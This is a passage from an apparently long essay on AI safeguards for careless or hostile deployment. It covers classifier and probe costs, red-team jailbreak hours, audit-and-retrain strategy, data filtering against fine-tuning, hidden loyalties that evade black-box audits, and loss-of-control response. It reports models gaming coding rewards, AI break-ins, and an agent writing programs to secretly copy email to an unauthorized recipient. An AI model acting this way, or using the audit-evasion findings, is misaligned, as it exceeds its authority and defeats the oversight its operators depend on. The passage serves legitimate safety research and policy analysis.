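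Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer version adds about 1% to compute. Most of the reduction from the earlier version comes from probes. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text is probably harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation.

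*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Probes make more mistakes on innocent scientific questions, so Anthropic doesn't let a probe block anything by itself. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and the two decide together. If the first check costs c for every exchange, the second costs 1, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

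c + p.

In an earlier design, the first check was a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second check and sent it about 10% of traffic. Average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second check on all traffic would use. With a probe as the first check, the first check uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second, so the average is about 0.055. That is about one-eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

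Kramár, Engels and colleagues found something similar at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their best probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks was about as accurate as asking a Gemini model to judge each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When they used the Gemini model only for the roughly 8% of requests where the probe's result was uncertain, the combination made fewer errors than the Gemini model alone, at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

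OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations on sensitive subjects, then has a larger model reason about them step by step. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that this safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

| Safeguard | Extra computing power | Share of requests refused | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% | 0.38% | Anthropic |
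| Anthropic's newer classifiers with a probe | about 1% | 0.05% | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's probe with a Gemini model | about 1/50 of the cost of using the Gemini model on every request | – | Kramár and colleagues |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning | up to 16% of the total in some launches | – | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's monitoring since the Hugging Face attack | roughly 20% of the model use it covers | – | OpenAI |

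Suppose a company uses half of its computing power to run models. A safeguard that adds 1% to that half takes 0.5% of the company's total. Ten employees with 3% of the total could easily run it on all traffic. With 1%, they would use half their share on it, and with 0.3%, they could cover 60% of the traffic. A safeguard that adds 20% takes 10% of the total, so the same three shares would cover 30%, 10% and 3% of the traffic. The size of the team's share therefore matters a lot for safeguards that need a lot of computing power, and much less for probes, which need little.

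#### Wrong refusals

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which probably overstates the improvement. Anthropic had earlier said that the rise in refusals with the first classifiers wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with their own version of the old one, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Two intermediate designs refused under 0.04% of requests. Some refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals is a little lower in each case.

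A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which few people chatting with a model would notice. It could be more of a nuisance to a company's own researchers, who increasingly leave AI agents to work through long tasks. If an agent's task involves 1,000 requests and each has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

At 0.38%, it would be 98%. The real figures would be lower if wrong refusals clustered. Still, interruptions like this get safeguards removed, so the ten would do better to record suspicious steps and review them later than to block them.

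#### Staff time

A safeguard that takes little compute to run can take a lot of work to build. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with work on the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, which is more than the whole team in Shlegeris's scenario. Testers also spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, which would take ten people more than a month of full-time work. This is good evidence for the critic's view of how complicated AI companies' systems are, and a ten-person team would have to start from somebody else's design.

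#### Misuse and misalignment

These systems look for dangerous questions about weapons or hacking, whereas the ten employees worry about the model itself. The compute figures should still apply, since a probe takes the same compute to run whatever it looks for. The accuracy figures may not, because Anthropic can write any number of dangerous questions to train on, but nobody has a collection of real scheming models. Researchers would have to train the probe on models they had deliberately made misaligned, and hope that it also recognised real scheming.

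### What a shorter test would miss

A rushed developer will be tempted to cut testing before a release. Anthropic's results give some idea of how much that matters, because Cunningham and colleagues recorded how long testers took to break each system. In the old classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight dangerous test questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. In one of the newer designs, they found one such jailbreak, after 100 hours. In the final system, they found only one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find and couldn't be exploited on every question. A tester with three working days would probably have found nothing in either of the newer systems.

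The total number of hours matters too. The testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 1,736 hours. If weaknesses turn up at random at that rate, the chance of finding at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1736).

This gives a 63% chance of at least one discovery in the full test, 39% in half of it and about 10% in a tenth of it. These figures are rough, because a rate estimated from a single discovery is very uncertain. But they show that a short test will usually find nothing, whether or not the system is safe. Managers who want to release the model can then truthfully say that the testers found no serious weakness.

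Test results also depend on who does the testing. For an earlier version with two classifiers, no participant in Anthropic's paid testing programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Hurried testers may also leave out difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on very long ones, such as those that include a whole codebase. Training probes on long inputs increased the cost of training more than tenfold, so they designed probes that handled long requests better without this training. A company that tested only on short requests would have missed the problem. Outsiders could help by building collections of difficult test cases in advance for insiders to run in a day or two.

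### Bumpers for short timelines

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes an alignment strategy for a developer that may be within a couple of years of automating much of AI research. The cycle of audits and retraining mentioned earlier comes from this strategy. It calls for about half a dozen different checks during fine-tuning and more monitoring after release. Like Hobbhahn's plan, it is meant for a company that can't wait for a scientific breakthrough.

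The strategy largely gives up on making highly confident arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic bases it on four claims:

- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model.
- Existing methods are probably good enough to align early AGI, at least under good conditions.
- Some known technique would probably reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm.
- Researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will work.

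The evidence in 2025 was encouraging but limited. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was getting good scores on coding tasks in ways its developers hadn't intended. Anthropic partly fixed this by changing the fine-tuning. Anthropic had also seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught, but such a model might still be undetected. The claim also predates the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

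A simple calculation shows what the strategy depends on. Let m be the chance that a training attempt produces a misaligned model. Say there are k checks, each of which catches half of all misaligned models, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. Then the chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed every check is

m/2ᵏ ÷ (m/2ᵏ + 1 − m).

| Chance that training produces a misaligned model | Misaligned despite passing 2 checks | Misaligned despite passing 6 checks |
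|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 69% | 12% |

Six mediocre checks help a lot if they are independent, but little more than one check if they all miss the same kind of model. To look for such blind spots, Anthropic wants researchers who know all the checks to build a misaligned model that is as likely as possible to pass them. If the model passes, the checks need improving. If the researchers can't build such a model, this is only weak evidence of safety, because they will have tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

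Each round of retraining also makes the checks less trustworthy, since the developers may select a model that is good at passing them. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without much harm. A handful of rounds could be too many for a developer with only two or three checks. If the tenth version is the first to pass, each attempt probably had a high chance of misalignment, so the bottom row of the table is more relevant.

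A rushed developer is more likely to run out of time than to use its checks so often that they become unreliable. In the earlier example, a company with a seven-week lead had time for two rounds. With six checks, the chance that at least one of two attempts passes is about 76% if half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, but only about 21% if 90% do. At 90%, the company will probably reach its deadline with a model it knows is faulty. Anthropic acknowledges that the plan then needs competitors and regulators to allow the developer more time. Although the strategy is designed for short timelines, it still relies on some lead time and a willing company when alignment turns out to be hard.

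Under Plan D, the ten employees could run the checks but couldn't order anyone to retrain the model. Retraining may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run, so managers would need a good reason to agree. The employees would first need to work out the probable cause of any problem they found. If the cause is one badly designed reward in one training task, the fix may be cheap enough for even an unconcerned company to accept.

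The strategy also works only up to some level of AI capability. Anthropic expects that AI systems far better than people at reasoning could be harder to align with existing methods and might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. It hopes that earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

### Research that one company can hand to another

Exportable research is safety work that one organisation does in a form that another can adopt quickly. Shlegeris thinks it is important because most people worried about AI catastrophe will not work at the careless company. What they should export depends on the version of the scenario they are in.

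If one careless company is clearly ahead, its models are the most dangerous. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies further behind should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own models. It would be strange for a company to help a rival while taking more risk itself, but it makes sense if the responsible company's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. They are less likely to be that weak when the companies are only weeks apart.

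If several companies are equally advanced and some of them are careless, each careless company could cause a catastrophe by itself. The ten employees at such a company should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there. They don't need to use their access to its models for research that would benefit everyone, because safety researchers at the more careful companies have equally good models and more freedom to publish.

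Methods already move between companies. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes worked about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being guarded, while adding almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Anthropic's work on probes and tested one of its designs against several of their own. They chose one of their own, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini. They wrote the paper as a case study for other developers who want to do the same. The idea took about a year at most to get from Anthropic's research to Google's product.

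OpenAI released a finished tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, which is an open-weight version of its internal safety model and applies whatever written policy the user gives it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the smaller released model scored 82.9% and 79.9% on two public content moderation tests, compared with 82.8% and 81.3% for the internal model, so it performed almost as well overall. But the released model can take a lot of time and computing power, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

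The two cases suggest a trade-off between ease of transfer and computing needs. OpenAI's tool reads ordinary text, so another company can use it with any model on the first day. A probe takes far less compute to run, but one trained on Claude's activations won't work on Gemini. Researchers who want to share a probe have to hand over the training examples, the code and clear instructions, and someone at the other company has to train a new probe on its own model. Ten employees could reasonably do that, and it is much easier than inventing the method.

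Companies may also start to test each other's models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported in September that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercial models. Neither would keep the other's data. Such testing would help a rushed company whose own tests had been too short. But it would cover models already on sale, so it would come too late for a model that was dangerous while its developer was still using it internally.

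The companies in these examples all spend a lot on safety already, and most of the methods guard against misuse, which can embarrass a company or get it sued. None of the examples involves a careless leading developer adopting a rival's safeguard against misalignment, which Shlegeris's scenario requires. Such a developer would have less reason to look for the method and might not trust the rival that offered it. The ten employees could still get a method adopted, because they would know which ones exist and could install one without asking the company to take an official position on misalignment.

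## Safety research for stolen, open or misused models

The ten employees in Plan D have little power, but they work at the company that runs the model, so they can add a probe, read the logs or ask for another round of training. Most plans go further and assume that whoever runs the model wants it to be safe. In hostile deployment, someone removes a model's safeguards or turns it against other people, and there may be no insider who objects.

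Many of the safeguards described so far stop working once someone outside the developer has a copy of the weights. Classifiers, probes and monitoring systems are separate from the model, so that person can run it without them. Alignment may not help either, because a model that reliably does what its operator wants will also do what a thief wants. The remaining protections are those the developer built into the weights beforehand and the steps other people have taken to protect themselves.

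| Case | Who runs the model | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A state or a criminal group | Warn others, and protect the next model better |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing about copies that people already have |
| Hidden loyalty | The developer, or customers who don't know about the loyalty | Look for it, unless the developer put it there |
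| War | A government that accepts high risk, perhaps with the developer's help | Refuse to help, if the government allows that |

### Safeguards that survive further training

Stolen and open weights create much the same technical problem, because whoever has them can continue to train the model. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred more training steps could consistently undo the safeguards of this kind then available.

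People who misuse AI models have very different resources. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that one hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. A safeguard that took a month and a lot of chips to undo might stop someone like that, but it would hardly delay a state.

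O'Brien and colleagues at Oxford, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They removed documents related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier checked some of them, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

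The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They stayed that way through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. Ordinary training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of the earlier safeguards. This matters for open models because many people retrain them for innocent reasons.

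The test was large by the standards of the field, but each run took only about 17 hours on two chips. A state could easily use a thousand times as much computing power.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second method. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

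| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

The ratio rises with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had a gentler setting than the others, so the results aren't fully comparable. The absolute numbers are less encouraging, since two million tokens is about as much text as 15 or 20 novels and roughly a ten-thousandth of the largest model's original training data. Suppression also did some damage to knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

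The two studies seem to disagree about filtering alone, which withstood 300 million tokens of further training in one and only 100,000 in the other. Most of the gap is probably because they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical articles, which can improve partly because the model picks up their vocabulary and style. When Glarou and Jaggi trained for longer and tested with medical questions instead, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones. But by then they did no worse than models trained with a finer filter, which hides individual medical words, so suppression's advantage over the best alternative may only be temporary.

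Filtering training data, however carefully, also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this well. Circuit breaking, an older method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made it harder. Combining the two methods helped against several attacks, but no defence they tested withstood further training together with supplied information. They point out that a person who can find the information for the model could also read it, so the model may not add much.

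O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could use this weakness to its advantage by training a model without the dangerous material and letting trusted customers look that material up in a separate database. A thief who stole the weights would still have to find the information elsewhere.

These safeguards work best for dangers that depend on specialised facts. Hacking and AI research depend on the same programming skills that customers pay for, so a developer can't filter those skills out and still sell the model. A state that steals weights to catch up in the AI race wants them mainly for AI research. Better security before the theft is the only safeguard that clearly helps against such a state.

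### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group and otherwise behaves normally. An executive could order the loyalty added, an employee could add it without permission, or an outsider could introduce it by slipping examples into the training data. Unlike a simple backdoor, which produces a fixed response to a fixed phrase, a hidden loyalty may affect the model's behavior in many situations that nobody listed in advance. Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued in 2025 that such loyalties to the heads of institutions could make coups easier. For example, an army whose AI systems were secretly loyal to one politician might not obey anyone else.

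Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a narrow secret loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They trained open Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. In test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when the conversation was about a different politician.

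They then audited the models from the outside, by talking to them and reading the replies. The auditors had five methods and collected 30 replies with each method for every model. Their success depended on what they already knew:

- If they knew only that a model might have a hidden goal or loyalty, they found nothing.
- If they also knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty, they still found nothing.
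- If they knew the politician's name instead, the best result for any method was 17%, and many methods still found nothing.

Petri, an automated auditing tool, did no better without the name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the activating situation, it got the three models to show the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations. Even this was poor evidence, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal.

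The scores were low partly because the loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in training, which makes it harder to find but also less dangerous. A better-funded attacker could presumably create a loyalty that appears more often. Lamerton and Roger also didn't examine the models' internal activity. Methods that do so may work better, since earlier researchers had found that simple probes can detect backdoors.

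Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones, gave a sample of 100 conversations to a small Claude model, and asked it to rate how worrying each was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Given the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but they allow a rough estimate of how the method would scale. Samples of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the checker caught perhaps 40% of them, and it also flagged two harmless ones each time. If only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, an auditor would have to check about 75,000 to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned one, and would get about 1,500 false alarms. A second, more careful check could remove most of those false alarms.

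It helps that instilling this loyalty took tens of thousands of examples, whereas a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000. To dilute those examples that much, an attacker would need hundreds of millions of harmless conversations. But Lamerton and Roger warn that newer data-poisoning methods use examples that look innocent, so a checker that reads them one by one might miss them all.

*AI Integrity* (2026), which is about defences against backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends combining both approaches. Auditors would have access to the training data and would test the model's internals and behaviour at every saved stage of training. This would be expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and attackers would adapt to the audits.

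#### Why openness about training helps

If the data is the best place to look, outsiders need to see it, and at present they mostly can't. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how METR collected information for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show the companies that each question had an obvious link to misalignment, and it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

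The author thinks Plan A's open research would make it much harder for a company to insert a secret loyalty into systems that governments and armies depend on. That seems right, since whoever inserted it would have to hide it from every rival's researchers as well as their own colleagues. But someone still has to confirm that the company trained the model on the data it showed and added nothing afterwards. Plan A's inspectors in the data centres could do some of this.

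The author doesn't expect companies or the US government to accept full openness, and thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. A government that buys AI for its army has the simpler option of refusing to buy a model unless its own auditors have seen the training data.

### A government at war

A government at war usually wants its AI systems to obey it, so it isn't opposed to safety itself. It accepts high risks because it considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover, as in Shlegeris's existential war regime.

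An example with invented numbers shows which safeguards it would still use. Say the government has a 40% chance of losing the war. A new AI system would halve that to 20%, but has a 10% chance of escaping its control. The chance of one disaster or the other falls from 40% to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%,

so the government deploys the system, which in peacetime would have been reckless. Now suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of escape to 5%. If it delays the system enough to raise the chance of defeat from 20% to 25%, the total is 28.75% and the government does without it. If it raises the chance of defeat only to 22%, the total is about 26% and the government should use it.

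The useful research for this case is therefore on safeguards that barely slow a system down, and researchers have to finish it before a war starts. Officers have their own reasons to want evidence that a system will stop when they order it to. Defence ministries and their contractors are the obvious funders, because others can't test the systems. Deciding in peacetime which systems to withdraw after a ceasefire would also help, since an army that has come to rely on a risky system may not want to give it up.

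### When people are already losing control

Any of these operators could lose control of a model, including a careful developer, but a thief who has just removed its safeguards seems especially likely to. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how ready governments and companies were for such incidents. They found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

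#### Who notices

Somani and colleagues found that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Developers can be slow to detect incidents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In November, OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

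If a thief or an anonymous user is running the model, no developer is monitoring it. A victim or the owner of the chips will probably be the first to notice a problem. Governments therefore have good reason to track large amounts of computing power and share what they learn, as Somani and colleagues recommend.

#### Who gets told

California and the EU require developers to report serious incidents, and New York soon will. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that reporting an incident does not deal with it, and that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. These laws apply to developers, so they do little about a criminal with a stolen copy. Somani and colleagues also want protected channels for employees who report a danger. These channels could reveal a hidden loyalty that the company's managers would be unlikely to report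 themselves.

#### What people can switch off

Although a company can switch off a model on its own servers, nobody can switch off every copy of an open model. The Future Society writes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them. Curi reports that a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI has support in both US parties and from some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

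112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which relays an article from Vox, lists last-resort options that RAND analysed for a malicious AI that had spread around the world. People could send another AI to destroy it, shut down the internet, or use the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion to disable electronics. The last two would do enormous harm, so a government would probably put off using them until very late.

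Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, where a response plan is no use, he argues for immediate spending on resilience so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, but for the less extreme reason that damaging incidents may become a regular part of life with AI.

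#### Plans and exercises

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing doesn't mean that officials know how they would respond to one. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), loss of control appears in a California law, the EU's code of practice for AI developers and a US Senate bill.

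RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council. They face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI and have to recommend what the government should do.

Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are also holding private exercises on what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expect a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The planning seems mainly political. Most of it concerns educating members of Congress who would write laws afterwards, which may be worthwhile but won't contain an incident.

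### Defences that need no help from the developer

Some defences work no matter who is running the model. The best developed is the screening of DNA orders. An AI can help design a dangerous virus or toxin, but someone who wants to make it usually has to order DNA from a supplier. The supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

AI can also disguise a dangerous sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* describes a test by Microsoft researchers and others. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the researchers used AI to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through the suppliers' screening software. The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After the researchers improved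 the software, about 3% still got through.

If someone ordered 20 variants and the software had a 3% chance of missing each one, there would be a 46% chance that at least one got through. But the software would also flag about 19 of them. A 3% miss rate is therefore quite good only if suppliers report suspicious orders to someone who acts on them, rather than just turning the customer away.

The experiment took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows whether the variants would have worked. It shows that screening software can recognise disguised sequences, but not that it has prevented an attack. Direct evidence of prevention will be hard to get because attempts appear to be rare. An executive at the supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

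On 5 November 2026 the US government replaced voluntary screening of DNA orders with a requirement for some buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that a federal standards agency has tested. The software must report flagged orders to the authorities. New laboratory machines that print DNA must block unscreened jobs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

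Private laboratories and individuals don't have to comply with the new US rules on synthetic DNA, and a later president could change the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes experts on other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum length for screening leaves a loophole, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many DNA printers that laboratories already own. The standards agency has a lot to do quickly and may not get enough money. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

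Congress could extend mandatory screening of DNA orders to everyone not already covered. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that two bills would do so in some form, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June asking for compulsory screening. AI companies give up very little by supporting this, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that the British government is considering a similar law.

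A single careless DNA supplier could still defeat screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and proposes screening as a topic for the US–China talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers. Neither approach would stop a government at war from making its own DNA.

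#### Faster software repair

The equivalent for cyberattacks is to fix software before attackers get models that can find its flaws. Curi writes that most cybersecurity professionals think the only answer to harmful open models is more AI for defenders.

AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at cyber tasks, so defenders have about that long to fix the flaws that the newest closed model can find before an open model can find them too. The table gives the share of those flaws still unfixed at that point, assuming maintainers start fixing them on the day the closed model comes out.

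| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Open models 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |

Fixing software quickly matters more here than a few months of extra delay, and a fix works only once people have installed it. Developers can help by giving maintainers early access to their best models. Theft of a frontier model would remove the delay altogether.

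Anthropic fixed 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, which suggests that one rich company can make repairs in bulk. That number doesn't show how many attacks failed as a result, or whether volunteers who maintain widely used free software could keep up. A better test would be to attack the repaired systems with last year's best model and see how often it still gets in.

### Who would list this work, and who could pay for it

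The next table repeats the earlier audit for these lines of work. As before, the entries are judgements about what each plan relies heavily on.

| Work | Audit from Plan C | Audit from Plans A to D | Who could do it or fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from theft | listed | listed | AI companies, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Safeguards that survive theft or release | absent | absent | Developers of open models, universities, public institutes such as AISI |
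| Detecting hidden loyalties | partly | partly | Foundations, and governments that buy AI |
| Openness about training | absent | listed, for Plan A | Governments, by requiring it; METR and other auditors |
| Safeguards for wartime use | absent | absent | Defence ministries |
| Response to loss of control | partly | partly | Governments, with AI companies and research groups such as RAND |
| DNA screening | absent | absent | DNA suppliers, legislators, standards agencies |
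| Faster software repair | absent | absent | Software companies, governments, large users of free software |

Hidden loyalties get a "partly" because Plan C's researchers would look for signs of scheming, and some of the same tests might reveal a loyalty. But those researchers work for the company, and its managers could keep them away from the relevant data if they wanted the loyalty there. Loss of control also gets a "partly" because Plan C's company would plan for its own systems escaping, but not for a stolen copy running on someone else's chips.

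Much of the missing work doesn't need a frontier company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on five chips at a Swiss university. But researchers need either a willing company or a government with a lot of computing power to check whether safeguards that work at one billion parameters still work in the far larger models that thieves would want.

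Plan C's hedge against theft is to package safety methods for the rival to adopt. This is sensible if the thief is another company in a hurry, but a thief who wants to use the model as a weapon will ignore the package. Even an auditor who thinks about theft can therefore miss some of the relevant safety work, and would find it only by asking what work people would want if the thief had no interest in safety.

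## How to divide research between favourable and unfavourable worlds

Research on stolen models and careless companies competes for people and money with research for careful companies that have months to spare. One way to compare them is to list the different ways AI development could go, or possible worlds, and estimate how much good each line of work would do in each one. The value of a line of work is then

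p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …,

where p is a world's probability and v is the good that the work does there.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Project X, research for a long pause, does 3 units of good in favourable worlds and none in unfavourable ones. Project Y, a safeguard for a careless company, does 1 unit in unfavourable worlds only. Project Z does 0.9 units in each.

| Project | Good in favourable worlds | Good in unfavourable worlds | Value if 5% of worlds are favourable | If 20% are | If 35% are |
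|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At 20%, Z has the highest value even though it isn't the best project in either world. X overtakes Y above 25%, but Z beats both between 10% and 30%.

The right percentage depends on the project. Research that needs an international agreement is useful only under something like Plan A, which its authors gave a 3–15% chance, while research that needs only a concerned leading company is useful in more worlds.

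Someone who can't decide between 5% and 35% should act as if the answer were 20%, and choose Z. If they could find out first, they would choose Y at 5% and X at 35%, for an average value of 1.0 instead of 0.9. So it is worth working out which world we are in, provided it doesn't take too long.

The field as a whole shouldn't put everyone on Z. Suppose each extra team on a project adds half as much as the team before. At 20%, three teams on Z produce about 1.6 units, while one team on each project produces a total of 2.3.

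### Playing to your outs

The case for planning on favourable worlds is that effort is wasted in a world that is already lost. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows the idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play as if she will draw one, rather than try to limit the damage.

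Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from a deck of 40, a 5% chance. A move that wins with either card is worth making even if it ruins her position in the other 95% of cases, because she loses those anyway. In the formula, v is zero in those worlds whatever she does, so they don't affect her choice.

Ladish doesn't think people working on AI know their outs. "You have to identify a real potential out before you can play to it," he writes, and this could mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Commenters thought this was a bigger problem than he allowed. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but someone working on AI who plays to the only out they can think of may ruin others they hadn't noticed. One commenter pointed out that the next few turns might go better than the player fears, in which case ordinary good play is usually best. Another imagined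 100 people playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way.

### Each convenient assumption leaves fewer worlds

Ladish was replying to "Death with Dignity", a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI. He wanted people to keep improving the odds anyway, and warned them not to assume something convenient on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. In a passage Ladish quotes, Yudkowsky says dignity means "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality".

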